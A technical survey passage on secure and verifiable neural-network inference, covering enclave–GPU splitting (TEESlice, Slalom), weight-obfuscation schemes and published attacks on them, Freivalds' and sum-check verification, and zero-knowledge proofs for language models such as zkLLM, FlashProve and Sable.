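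Moving more layers into the enclave helps, but the table shows that preventing theft requires running an average of 82% to 95% of the arithmetic there, compared with 11% to 30% in YerbaBuena's cuts. The amount also varied so much between models and datasets that developers would have to test each one separately. Zhang and colleagues attribute the weakness to fine-tuning the whole model on private data before splitting it, because every layer may then contain private information. Their attack depends on a related public model, so these results may not apply to a model trained from scratch that has no close public equivalent.

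### Keeping only the privately trained weights inside

If private training is the problem, one solution is to exclude the exposed part of the model from that training. *eNNclave* (Schlögl and Böhme, 2020) kept all the confidential weights in the last layers of the network. When Zhang and colleagues tested this design with public early layers, accuracy fell by 34% on average.

Zhang and colleagues' own design, TEESlice, loses much less. The developer takes a public model as a fixed backbone and trains small extra pieces, called slices, on the private data. Each slice takes the output of one backbone layer and feeds into a later one. The developer repeatedly removes the least important slices and retrains the rest, as long as accuracy stays within 1% of the original model's. The slices and the non-linear steps run in the enclave. The GPU runs only the backbone's linear layers, whose weights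 are already public. The enclave blinds the data it sends to the GPU and can check the results, much as Slalom does.

TEESlice kept about 5% of the arithmetic in the enclave on average. Stolen copies were 1.23 times as accurate as those from a fully enclosed model, and guesses about the training data were no better than chance. The protected models mostly kept their accuracy, although ResNet18 dropped from 79.9% to 76.8% on one dataset. On a desktop computer with SGX and an NVIDIA GTX 1080, TEESlice was 6 to 47 times as fast as running the whole model in the enclave. Running the model on the same GPU without protection was still 1.4 to 12 times as fast as TEESlice.

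TEESlice's designers ran these security tests themselves, using the same attack that had defeated the other splits. Giving the attacker up to 30,000 labelled pictures made no significant difference. However, the design only suits models that consist of a public model plus a small private addition. A company that trains a large model from scratch has no public backbone to leave outside the enclave, so the enclave would have to hold the whole model.

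### Disguising the weights

Several designs for language models leave the large weight matrices outside the enclave but disguise them. The enclave replaces a matrix W with W̃, the GPU multiplies the input X by W̃, and the enclave corrects the result to get XW.

The correction must take little computation, which limits how good the disguise can be. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that adding a completely random matrix R to W would hide W well, but the enclave would then have to subtract XR, which takes as much work to calculate as XW. Designers therefore choose simpler disguises, such as shuffling the columns of W, multiplying each column by a secret number, or adding a mask with a simple structure. These leave patterns that an attacker can use. Zhang and colleagues, for example, recovered 95% of the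 weights that ShadowNet had disguised.

A recent series of attacks and repairs follows from this problem. According to Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*, a 2025 paper called *Game of Arrows* broke five such schemes. Shuffling and rescaling don't change the direction of a column, if one pictures it as an arrow, so an attacker can match each column to its counterpart in the public model. The same paper proposed a repair, ArrowCloak, which turns each column wᵢ into

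pᵢwᵢ + qᵢv

before shuffling. Here pᵢ and qᵢ are secret numbers that differ between columns, and v is a secret direction that all the columns share.

Liu and colleagues broke ArrowCloak by exploiting the shared direction, which leaves a common pattern across the matrix. They needed only the disguised weights and the public model the developer had started from, and did not have to query the protected model. In six tests, they matched at least 99.9% of the columns correctly. The classifiers they rebuilt gave the same answer as the originals for 94.4% to 99.5% of test inputs.

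The ArrowCloak paper argued that recovering the weights would mean solving Learning with Errors, a problem that cryptographers believe is hard. Liu and colleagues found that this argument runs in the wrong direction, because it rewrites ArrowCloak to look like Learning with Errors. A proof would have to show that anyone who can break ArrowCloak can also solve Learning with Errors.

Using more shared directions makes the attack less effective but requires more computation. Increasing the number from 64 to 512 reduced the rebuilt model's agreement with the original from 95.5% to 48.1%, about what guessing would give on that two-way task. For a 768-by-768 matrix, correcting for 512 directions takes about 786,000 multiplications for each fragment of text. The original layer takes only 590,000, so running it inside the enclave would require less computation.

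Zhou and colleagues then showed that the disguises in seven published schemes are all combinations of four basic operations, and designed an attack on the most general combination. The attack requires a related public model, a small amount of labelled data and several differently disguised copies of the same weights. Some systems supply these copies because they regularly change the disguise for security. Zhou and colleagues report extracting accurate copies of models protected by earlier schemes. They also propose two new operations that stop their attack on average, but acknowledge that they did not test these operations against an attack adapted to them. ArrowCloak also stopped the attack it was designed to stop, so this result is weak evidence that the new operations will remain secure.

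Some systems also add random noise to the data they send to the GPU. The enclave has to compute the noise's effect on the result, and to save time it can prepare a few noise vectors in advance and keep recombining them. Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, showed that this shortcut undermines a scheme called TransLinkGuard. By observing data passing between the enclave and the GPU, they recovered the secrets of one layer of an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model in about six minutes. Unlike the attacks that compare weights, theirs doesn't require a public version of the model.

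### Results that nobody checks

YerbaBuena detects tampering with the encrypted pictures, but it does not check the probabilities returned by the BackNet, the part of the model outside the enclave. A dishonest operator could make up these probabilities, and the enclave would look up the class names, encrypt them and send them to the user as a genuine result. Remote attestation wouldn't reveal the fraud, because it covers only the code inside the enclave.

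Soter and a later system, TSQP, try to detect tampering by mixing test inputs in with the real data. The enclave already has the right answers to the tests, so it can spot a wrong one. Soter creates each test by combining ten stored inputs, which is fast but makes the tests recognizable. Saini and colleagues found that an attacker who controls the host can learn to tell the tests apart from real data, then answer them correctly while altering the other results.

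## Slalom: handing the matrix arithmetic to an untrusted GPU and checking it

*Slalom* (Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh, 2019) splits a neural network between an enclave and an ordinary GPU in the same machine. The enclave computes the non-linear steps, which make up only about 1.5% of the computation in VGG16, and hands all the linear layers to the GPU. It checks every result the GPU returns, whereas Soter relies on planted tests. It also masks each layer's input with random values before sending it, so the host can't read the intermediate values, which YerbaBuena leaves exposed.

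### Freivalds' check

Rusins Freivalds published the checking method in 1977. The enclave sends the GPU two matrices, A and B, and gets back a matrix C that should equal AB. To check C, the enclave picks a random vector s and compares Cs with A(Bs). If C is correct, the two always match.

For example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the GPU returns 51 in place of 50. If the enclave picks s = (3, 2), then Bs is (27, 37) and A(Bs) is (101, 229), while Cs is (101, 231). The mismatch exposes the error. For any other vector s = (s₁, s₂), the two sides are

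A(Bs) = (19s₁ + 22s₂, 43s₁ + 50s₂)

Cs = (19s₁ + 22s₂, 43s₁ + 51s₂).

They differ by exactly s₂, so the error goes undetected only if s₂ is zero. If the enclave draws s₂ from a million possible values, the chance of that is one in a million.

The same reasoning covers any wrong C, because C − AB then has at least one nonzero entry. Whatever the other elements of s are, at most one value of the element that multiplies this entry can make the row's product with s equal zero. The chance of missing an error is therefore at most one divided by the number of values the enclave draws each element of s from.

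The check takes little computation because it only multiplies matrices by vectors. For matrices with n rows and n columns, computing Bs, A(Bs) and Cs takes n² multiplications each, or 3n² in total, while computing AB the usual way takes n³. With n = 4,096, this is about 50 million multiplications instead of 69 billion. But in Tramèr and Boneh's tests with matrices of up to 2,048 rows, checking a product inside the enclave was only four to eight times as fast as computing it there, far below the factor of more than 300 expected from the multiplication counts. The enclave probably spent most of its time fetching the matrices from memory.

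Slalom keeps s secret inside the enclave because a host that knew s before returning C could falsify C and still pass the check. If s were (3, 2), for example, the host could add 2 to the first entry in a row of C and subtract 3 from the second, and the two changes would cancel out. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026) adds a precaution to a similar check. Its enclave freezes the returned matrix before drawing s and then uses only the frozen copy, so the host can't change the numbers after the check.

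Freivalds' check doesn't require an enclave. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026), for example, uses it to confirm that a GPU carried out the multiplications assigned to it. But whoever runs the check needs the matrices, so a customer who isn't allowed to see a model's weights can't run it. The provider could publish a commitment, a fingerprint that fixes the weights without revealing them, but *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) points out that a commitment isn't enough to run the check. In Slalom, the enclave knows the weights and checks the results for the customer.

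### Checking a single input

The saving disappears if one of the two matrices is a single row or column. *Maverick* (2026) notes that the check then takes about as much work as the multiplication itself. This is the normal case when a fully connected layer processes one picture, because the layer multiplies a vector x by a weight matrix W.

Slalom gets around this by using the fact that a trained model's weights don't change. The enclave picks s once, computes t = Ws in advance and stores both vectors. When the GPU returns an output y, the enclave only has to check that

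y · s = x · t.

For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the check takes 8,192 multiplications instead of nearly 17 million. The enclave also no longer needs to hold the full weights in memory while answering requests. For VGG16, this cuts the memory required from 550 MB to 36 MB, which fits comfortably inside an early SGX enclave.

### The chance that a wrong answer gets through

Tramèr and Boneh draw each element of s from about a million (2²⁰) integers and check every layer twice with independent vectors. A wrong result passes one check with probability at most 1/2²⁰ and both with probability at most 1/2⁴⁰, which cryptographers call 40 bits of security.

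A network can give a wrong final answer only if at least one layer returns a wrong result that passes. The chance of this is no greater than the sum of the chances for the individual layers, so for 50 layers it is at most

50 / 2⁴⁰ ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹¹,

or about 1 in 22 billion. The bound doesn't depend on how much computing power the host has, although it does assume that the host can't predict the enclave's random numbers.

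Slalom can reuse the same secret vectors for many pictures, but each additional check adds a little to the total risk. Over a million pictures, the chance that even one wrong answer gets through is at most about 1 in 22,000. A dishonest operator is still very likely to be caught, because a single failed check reveals the tampering.

### Hiding the input

To hide the data, Slalom uses the defining property of a linear layer f, which is that f(x + r) = f(x) + f(r). Before any customer data arrives, the enclave picks a random mask r and computes f(r). When the real input x arrives, it sends x + r to the GPU, which returns f(x + r). The enclave then subtracts the stored value:

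f(x + r) − f(r) = f(x).

With ordinary numbers, the mask wouldn't hide everything. If x lies between 0 and 10 and r between 0 and 100, a total of 108 reveals that x is at least 8. Slalom therefore works in a finite field, which here means keeping only the remainder after dividing by a prime number p. If p is 23, the weight is 3, the input is 5 and the mask is 20, the enclave sends the GPU the remainder of 5 + 20, which is 2. The GPU multiplies this by 3 and returns 6. The enclave has already computed the remainder of 3 × 20, which is 14. It subtracts 14 from 6 to get −8, which is equivalent to 15, the correct answer to 3 × 5. The host learns nothing about the input from the 2, because every possible input would have produced it with the same probability.

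Neural networks normally use fractions, which Slalom has to convert to whole numbers. It multiplies each weight and input by 256 and rounds the result, so a weight of 0.731 becomes 187. The prime must be larger than any value that arises in the computation, or the remainders would no longer match the true results. Tramèr and Boneh used 2²⁴ − 3, or 16,777,213. Rounding reduced VGG16's accuracy from 71.0% to 70.6% and the 50-layer ResNet's from 76.9% to 76.4%.

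The enclave must use each mask only once, because if it hid two inputs, x and x′, with the same r, the host could subtract one message from the other and learn x − x′. With fresh masks, the scheme is a one-time pad, which no amount of computing power can break. In practice, the enclave generates its masks from a short secret seed, so security also depends on the quality of the random number generator.

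### How much faster Slalom was

Tramèr and Boneh ran Slalom on real SGX hardware, in a machine with an Intel Core i7-6700 desktop processor and an NVIDIA TITAN XP graphics card. They compared it with running the whole model inside the enclave, using a single processor thread in both cases.

| Model | Speed with results checked (whole model in enclave = 1) | Speed with results checked and inputs hidden |
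|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 20.3 | 10.7 |
| MobileNet | 3.6 | – |
| MobileNet, simplified | 6.4 | 4.1 |
| ResNet, 18 to 152 layers | 6.6–14.4 | 4.4–9.0 |

The gains depend on how much arithmetic a layer does per input or output number, because the enclave has to handle all those numbers itself. VGG16 does a lot of arithmetic per number, while MobileNet's designers minimized it so that the model could run on phones. The simplified MobileNet removes a non-linear step between two linear ones, which lets the enclave check both at once. The abstract's range of 6 to 20 times for checked results leaves out the standard MobileNet. The private ResNet figures are provisional because those runs carried out all the necessary operations but lacked properly constructed values for removing the masks. They measure the running time of a private classifier that didn't yet fully work.

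Most of VGG16's gain doesn't seem to come from avoiding SGX's slow paging, which the enclave needs because the model doesn't fit in its protected memory. When Tramèr and Boneh repeated the test on the same processor outside an enclave, checking results from the GPU was still 19.5 times as fast as computing everything on the processor, or 8.1 times as fast with masking as well.

Slalom was still far slower than an unprotected GPU. Tramèr and Boneh estimated that the GPU alone was at least 50 times as fast as the enclave. On MobileNet, the GPU classified 900 pictures a second and the enclave 16. With both protections, VGG16 therefore ran at no more than about a fifth of the GPU's full speed. The standard MobileNet, with its results checked but its inputs unmasked, would classify around 58 pictures a second, about one-sixteenth of the GPU's speed.

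The GPU accounted for at most 10% of Slalom's running time, and the enclave's checking and masking took up nearly all the rest. Even an infinitely fast GPU would therefore speed Slalom up by only about 11%, whereas unprotected models would get the full benefit of better hardware. Other jobs can use the GPU while it is idle, though, and Slalom used 3.4 to 17.1 times less energy per picture than the enclave alone.

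The enclave and the GPU have to be close together because they exchange data at every linear layer. In VGG16, this adds up to more than 50 MB per image, which would take at least four seconds to transfer over a 100-megabit-per-second internet connection.

### Visible weights and work done in advance

Slalom hides the customer's data from the server but not the model's weights, which the GPU needs in readable form. This suits a cloud company that runs its own model for customers, or anyone who runs a public model. It doesn't help a customer who wants to upload a secret model to a rented server. Schemes that disguise the weights, such as ShadowNet and TransLinkGuard, are meant for this case, but attackers have broken several of them.

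The speeds for private inference also exclude the time to prepare the masks. Computing f(r) takes the same arithmetic as running the linear layer on real data, and the enclave has to do it because the GPU would otherwise learn r. Slalom therefore does this work earlier but doesn't reduce it. Tramèr and Boneh say this makes sense when data arrives irregularly but must be processed quickly. A hospital that receives most of its scans in the morning could prepare masks overnight, but a service that is busy around the clock would run out of masks, and its long-run speed would drop to roughly that of the enclave alone.

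Storage is another constraint. The enclave can regenerate r from the seed, but it has to keep every f(r) until it needs it, usually encrypted on the host's disk or in ordinary memory. VGG16's linear layers produce 13.6 million output values per picture, so at four bytes each, the enclave has to store about 54 MB for every picture it expects to process.

Slalom's scheme doesn't work for training because the stored values Ws and f(r) both depend on the weights, which change after every batch. The enclave would have to recompute these values each time, which would cancel out the time saved by using the GPU. It could still check results without stored values by training on very large batches, where Freivalds' original check is efficient, but that wouldn't hide the data. Rounding is also harder during training because the size of the weights can change a lot. Tramèr and Boneh left training as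 an open problem.

### Why attention is different

Slalom's experiments covered image classifiers, but today's language models are transformers, which also contain a step called attention that determines how strongly each token draws on the tokens before it. The model calculates three matrices from the input: the queries Q, the keys K and the values V. It multiplies Q by Kᵀ (K with its rows and columns swapped) to get a score for each pair of tokens, turns the scores into proportions with a non-linear function called softmax, and multiplies the result by V.

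Slalom can handle the calculation of Q, K and V because each is the input multiplied by fixed weights. The product QKᵀ is a problem because both matrices depend on the customer's prompt. To hide them, the enclave would have to mask both, with random matrices R and S. The GPU would then return

(Q + R)(K + S)ᵀ = QKᵀ + QSᵀ + RKᵀ + RSᵀ.

The enclave needs only the first term, QKᵀ. It can compute RSᵀ in advance, but not QSᵀ or RKᵀ, because Q and K depend on the prompt. Computing either of those two takes as many multiplications as computing QKᵀ itself, so the enclave could more quickly compute QKᵀ without the GPU.

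Freivalds' check still works because it doesn't require either matrix to be fixed. The enclave multiplies the returned scores by s and compares the result with Q(Kᵀs). For a prompt of 2,048 tokens and vectors with 128 elements, the check takes about 4.7 million multiplications, compared with 537 million for the full product. This reduction applies when the model reads a long prompt all at once. When the model generates its answer one token at a time, Q has only one row, and a check done from scratch takes as much work as the multiplication. The enclave can verify most of a prompt's attention calculation with little work, but it can't use Slalom's method to hide that calculation from the GPU.

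### Slalom's method in language models

In *SpliTEE*, Batan Arachchige, Carpentier and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed test of Slalom's masking on language models. They ran two small models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, on a server with an Intel TDX enclave and an ordinary GPU. The enclave computed attention and the other non-linear steps, and the GPU did most of the multiplications by fixed weights.

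Their measurements also give a more recent figure for the gap between enclaves and GPUs. The GPU alone was 10 to 27 times as fast as the enclave for answers of up to 800 tokens. On average, generating text with Llama took 14 times as long in the TDX enclave as on the GPU, and 13 times as long on the same processor with no protection. Nearly all of the gap therefore comes from using a CPU instead of a GPU.

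Splitting the work gave a much smaller speedup than it had for image classifiers. Without masking, the split model was about twice as fast as running the whole model in the enclave. Much of the work stayed on the slower processor, and the two processors had to exchange data for every layer and every token.

Batan Arachchige and colleagues also showed that the masks are necessary. They trained an attacker on 1,800 prompts to reconstruct a prompt from the values the GPU receives. Reconstructions from unmasked values scored about 80% on a measure of similarity in meaning to the original. Even values taken just before the model's final step gave a score of 77%, though YerbaBuena's designers would expect little resemblance to the input at that point.

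Slalom's rounding changed these models' output, so a customer can't expect the protected model to give the same answers as the original. When the researchers compared 100 answers of 200 tokens each with those of the unmodified model, none matched exactly, and only 20% of the tokens were the same. The token figure overstates the difference, because a single changed word early in an answer alters everything after it. The answers still scored 93% for similarity in meaning, and in the one full example the researchers print, Slalom's version answers the question correctly.

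SpliTEE avoids rounding by adding random noise to ordinary fractions and subtracting its effect afterwards. At its main setting, 84% of answers matched the original exactly, and the attacker's reconstructions scored only about 5%. SpliTEE was also up to 43% faster than the researchers' version of Slalom, but the comparison slightly disadvantages Slalom. The researchers kept one of the three largest matrices in each layer inside the enclave for both systems. SpliTEE needs this because its noise would otherwise cause large errors, but Slalom's masks don't have this problem.

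SpliTEE also gives weaker guarantees. Its noise limits what the GPU can learn from one masked token, but the same prompt affects the data sent for many layers and many generated tokens. Batan Arachchige and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee covering all of this data would require an overwhelming amount of noise, so they rely partly on the fact that their own attack failed. They also assume that the GPU follows instructions and therefore leave out Freivalds' check, so a dishonest operator could change the answers without being noticed.

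Other designs try to move attention to the GPU as well. Batan Arachchige and colleagues describe an earlier system, TwinShield, which masks the fixed-weight layers as Slalom does but disguises the attention data by multiplying it by secret numbers and shuffling it. They object that this disguise has no security proof and may be open to algebraic attacks. They are promoting a rival system and do not describe a working attack, but similar combinations of scaling and shuffling have failed to protect weights.

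*Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026) focuses on checking the GPU's work. Its system, VeriAttn, runs all of attention on the GPU and returns only what the enclave needs for verification. In most split designs, the GPU instead sends the attention scores to the enclave for softmax and waits for the results. The exponentials in softmax produce fractions that don't fit into a finite field, so VeriAttn uses a version of Freivalds' check with random vectors drawn from a normal distribution. Arithmetic with fractions introduces small rounding errors, so the check has to accept results that are nearly right. An attacker might be able to hide a small change within that margin, which the original check would almost certainly catch. The check also doesn't hide the prompt.

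### The temptation to reuse masks

Single-use masks are much harder to supply for language models, because every generated token needs a new set. In Llama-3.2-3B, two of the steps in each of the 28 layers, and the final layer, produce about 587,000 values per token. At four bytes per value, an 800-token answer would use up nearly 2 GB of stored values, not counting the other steps.

An enclave that computes its masks on demand, rather than in advance, is very slow. Saini and colleagues measured this for an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model on an SGX server, using a single processor thread and masking one step in each layer. The first token took 187 seconds with fresh masks and 3.6 seconds with masks recombined from a small stored set.

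That shortcut allowed them to break TransLinkGuard. Suppose the enclave makes every mask by mixing the same ten stored vectors in random proportions. The step they attacked takes inputs with 14,336 elements, so truly random masks would vary in 14,336 independent directions, but these vary in at most ten. An attacker who controls the host can feed the enclave an input of all zeros, and the enclave returns the mask alone. After slightly more than ten such requests, the attacker knows all ten directions and can filter them out of any later message. Whatever remains comes from the data the masks were supposed to hide. Storing more vectors, or mixing a random subset of them each time, only made the attack take longer.

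The attack doesn't work against Slalom as Tramèr and Boneh designed it, because Slalom draws each mask from the whole field and uses it only once. The attack does threaten anyone who adapts Slalom to a large language model and reuses masks to save time.

Bruhns, Berndt and colleagues (2024), in *Slalom at the Carnival*, propose a more careful way to speed up the preparation. Their protocol, Carnival, relies on the subset sum problem, which is to find a secret selection from a long list of numbers, given the list and the selection's total. This can be extremely hard, and the total looks random. The enclave can build a mask by adding up a secret selection of publicly known vectors. Since the layer is linear, adding up its outputs for the same vectors gives f(r) without further matrix multiplication. The pool of vectors has to be large for this to be safe. With fewer vectors than the input has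 elements, the masks would again cover only some of the possible directions, and an attacker could filter them out.

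## SafetyNets and its successors: proofs of correct computation without an enclave

Slalom's checks require an enclave next to the GPU. A remote customer can check an answer without an enclave if the server supplies a proof that the answer is correct. The proof is a set of numbers that will almost certainly fail a test if the answer is wrong, so the customer doesn't have to trust the server's chips or their makers. Ghodsi, Gu and Garg (2017) described *SafetyNets*, which they believed was the first such system for neural networks.

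### The sum-check protocol

In SafetyNets, the client asks the server random questions and checks that the answers are consistent with each other. The questions follow the sum-check protocol, a 1992 method for checking claims about long sums, such as the entries of a matrix product.

Suppose a neuron has the weights 1, 2, 3 and 4 and receives the inputs 2, 1, 3 and 2. The server claims that the weighted sum is 21. Number the four positions 00, 01, 10 and 11, and write a formula that gives the weight at each position and another that gives the input:

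W(x₁, x₂) = 1 + 2x₁ + x₂

Y(x₁, x₂) = 2 + x₁ − x₂

The claim is that W × Y, added up over the four positions, equals 21. The server adds up over x₂ only, leaves x₁ as an unknown, and sends the result:

h(x₁) = 4 + 9x₁ + 4x₁²

The client checks that h(0) + h(1) = 4 + 17 = 21. It then picks a random number, say 5, and calculates h(5) = 149. The server has to show that W × Y, with x₁ fixed at 5, adds up to 149 over the two values of x₂. It sends k(x₂) = 77 − 4x₂ − x₂², and the client checks that k(0) + k(1) = 77 + 72 = 149. The client picks another random number, say 3, and calculates k(3) = 56. Finally, it calculates W(5, 3) × Y(5, 3) = 14 × 4 = 56 for itself and accepts the answer because the two results match.

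If the server claims 22 instead, the true h fails the first check, so the server has to send a false one, such as 4 + 10x₁ + 4x₁². At x₁ = 5, this gives 154 instead of 149, so the server now has to defend another false claim. The two formulas agree only at 0, so the server avoids this only if the client happens to pick 0. Any two different quadratic formulas agree at two points at most. SafetyNets works with remainders modulo a prime that is usually far larger than a billion billion, so a lucky pick is very unlikely. Over a whole network, the chance of missing a wrong answer was below 1 in 2³⁰, or about one in a billion.

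For four numbers, this is more work than adding them up. The protocol saves work on whole layers, because the client can test a layer's entire output at one random point. Sum-check turns the claim about that point into one claim about the weights and another about the layer's input. The client knows the weights, so it can check the first claim. The second is about the previous layer's output, so the client works backwards until it reaches the original input, which it also has. The server does not have to send the outputs of the intermediate layers. For a batch of 2,048 inputs, the client and server exchanged less than 8 KB, far less than Slalom's enclave and GPU exchange for a single picture.

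### What SafetyNets could run

The protocol handles only additions and multiplications. It cannot use ReLU, the activation function in most networks, because replacing negative numbers with zero requires a comparison. SafetyNets squares each number instead. It also adds up neighbouring values where other networks pick the largest. Softmax can appear only in the last layer, where the client computes it.

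Squaring makes the numbers grow quickly. Like Slalom, SafetyNets scales up weights and inputs and rounds them to integers. With a scaling factor of 16 for both, the largest value in a small digit classifier was 1.3 × 10¹⁵. With a factor of 32, it was 2.6 × 10¹⁸, too large for arithmetic modulo the prime 2⁶¹ − 1. That classifier has only two squaring steps, so the method would not extend to a network with dozens of layers.

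Ghodsi and colleagues tested this classifier on handwritten digits, and tested a second network, with three hidden layers of 2,000 neurons, on speech. Both were about as accurate as versions with ReLU. The client could check the speech network's results 8 to 82 times as fast as it could run the network, with the largest gains for large batches. Producing the proofs added only 5% to the server's running time.

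By contrast, *Slalom* puts SafetyNets' throughput at no more than 1/200 of that of a network running inside an enclave, but it uses a different baseline. Ghodsi and colleagues compared the server's work with running the same network in the same whole-number arithmetic, which is much slower on a normal processor than floating-point arithmetic. Their 5% figure therefore leaves out the slowdown from converting the network into a form that the server can prove.

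### A slow trusted chip that checks a fast one

Proofs can also replace trust in a chip factory. *Verifiable ASICs* (Wahby, Howald and colleagues, 2016) considers a government that designs a chip but must send it to a foreign factory, which could add malicious circuits. The paper's system, Zebra, pairs a fast chip from the untrusted factory with a slow one from an older factory that the government trusts. The fast chip computes results and proofs, and the slow chip checks them.

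This is worthwhile only if the two chips together use fewer resources than doing the whole computation on the trusted chip. In earlier systems, proving a result took at least 100,000 times as much work as computing it. But old chips also use far more energy than newer ones. One multiplication in Zebra's arithmetic takes 220 nanojoules on a 350-nanometre chip, about 1,000 times the 0.21 nanojoules it takes on a 45-nanometre chip.

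Wahby and colleagues estimate that Zebra breaks even when the untrusted chip is more than a decade ahead of the trusted one and the computation has tens of thousands of operations. (*Slalom* cites them for a gap of over two decades, which is not their figure.) Their estimates come from circuit simulations and a cost model, mostly for a 350-nanometre chip checking a 7-nanometre one. On large transforms used in signal processing, Zebra performed two to three times better than the trusted chip alone, but still orders of magnitude worse than the untrusted chip without proofs.

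A GPU's speed advantage over an enclave of similar age is too small to make up for the extra work of producing proofs of this kind. Tramèr and Boneh therefore used Freivalds' check, which adds no work for the GPU.

### Proofs for language models

The client in SafetyNets needs the model's weights, as it does for Freivalds' check. With a zero-knowledge proof, the client doesn't need them. The provider publishes a commitment to its weights, and each proof shows, without revealing the weights, that the committed ones produced the answer. In many systems, the server also derives the random challenges from a hash of the proof so far instead of receiving them from the client, so anyone can check the finished proof later.

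Newer systems can also handle ordinary activation functions with lookup tables. Each table lists every permitted input with its correct output, and the server proves that each pair it used is in the table. A table for 24-bit inputs would need nearly 17 million rows. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) describes splitting each number into pieces of 5 to 12 bits, which allows much smaller tables.

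In 2024, the zkLLM system applied these methods to models with up to 13 billion weights. Proving one pass over 2,048 tokens took 803 seconds on an NVIDIA A100. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports a separate run of zkLLM on the 7-billion-weight Llama 2, which took 388 seconds to prove and 2.4 seconds to check.

*DiFR* (2025) includes the frequently repeated estimate that zkLLM would need 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer. This assumes a new 803-second proof for every token. But once the answer exists, one pass over the whole text recalculates the model's prediction at every position, so more recent systems prove the entire sequence at once.

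| System | Model | Tokens proved per second | Proof size | Time to check | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, 2024 | Llama 2, 13 billion weights | 2.6 | Under 0.2 MB | 2.4 s (7-billion version) | About 2,300 times |
| Attestable, 2026 | Gemma 4, 31 billion | 53 | 4.6–8.3 MB | – | About 120 times |
| FlashProve, 2026 | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion (17 billion used per token) | 110 | 18.8 MB | 17 s | 72–94 times |
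| Sable, 2026 | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 44 | 141 MB | 19 s | 41–50 times |

Each system ran on a single GPU, but not the same type. The slowdowns for zkLLM and Attestable are rough estimates that assume two operations per weight for each token and GPUs that sustain 150 trillion operations a second (A100) and 400 trillion (H100). The slowdowns for FlashProve and Sable are their developers' measurements. FlashProve's baseline is vLLM, a widely used inference program, while Sable's is its own program for running the whole-number version of the model, so Sable's lower figure doesn't show that it is more efficient. The baselines also process a known text all at once. Generating text one token at a time uses a GPU less efficiently, so proofs would probably slow a chatbot's answer by a smaller factor.

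The figures from Attestable, a company, deserve the most caution because they come from a blog post and, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, the company itself labels them alpha results. Speeds also depend heavily on the length of the text. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, list a peak of 174 tokens a minute for another system, DeepProve, on the small model GPT-2. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports 104 seconds for 16 tokens on a different machine, or about nine tokens a minute.

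Xia and colleagues attribute the remaining slowdown mainly to the type of arithmetic and the amount of data. AI chips are designed for 8- and 16-bit numbers, while proofs use numbers of 31 to 256 bits. The server must also account for every intermediate value. A single fine-tuning step of a 7-billion-weight model required allocating about 2.9 TB of GPU memory in total, which fitted on an 80 GB GPU only because the software processed one layer at a time.

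### What a valid proof covers

Anthropic released FlashProve in November 2026 as a research prototype. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that committing to the model's weights takes 39 minutes and that one commitment covers about 16 million requests. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens on the same model, and that FlashProve would take about nine seconds.

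By default, a FlashProve proof covers only one generated token per request, and the text can't exceed 1,024 tokens. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves every token of a reply, including the random sampling and the decision to stop, for texts of up to 16,384 tokens. At 4,096 tokens, a proof takes 92.5 seconds and costs about 6.4 cents in rented GPU time.

Both systems prove the output of a whole-number version of the model, which differs slightly from the model people normally use. Sable's version of Qwen2.5 picks the same most likely token as the original at 86.3% of positions. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that FlashProve's developers compared 192 replies from ordinary floating-point inference with their version's top choices, and none matched throughout. An honest provider that kept its normal software would therefore fail an exact check,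 so it would have to serve the whole-number version to its customers.

### Proofs of training

Proving that a company trained a model as it claims is harder, because the proof has to cover the backward pass and the weights change at every step. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) cites a system that proved each update in under a second, but for a network with only 10 million weights. VeriLoRA, which Xia and colleagues review, handles models with 3 to 13 billion weights but trains only a small set of weights added to them. Proving one step takes 122 to 249 seconds, about a thousand times as long as running it.

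At the same ratio, proving the training of the largest Llama 2 model would take around 177,000 years on one A100, or nearly two years on 100,000 of them. This assumes that each GPU sustains 150 trillion operations a second during ordinary training.

*zkLLMPoT* (2026) avoids this by proving only that a finished model reaches a claimed score on inputs an auditor chooses. The time needed doesn't depend on the length of training. For a 13-billion-weight model and 512 tokens, it is 131 seconds, although this figure is the sum of timings for separate operations on synthetic data, not a measurement of a complete run. The proof can't show which data the company used.

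### Why floating-point results differ

Floating-point numbers keep a fixed number of significant digits, so the order in which they are added can change the sum. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two fours first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A GPU divides a long sum among many small processors, and the order in which it combines their results depends on the chip, the software and the number of requests it is handling.

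The differences are tiny, but they build up from layer to layer. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a small difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the output may then change too. Lower precision makes the differences larger. In tests with four language models, *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that the probability of the top token varied roughly 5 to 11 times as much in BF16, a common 16-bit format, as in FP16, which keeps more digits.

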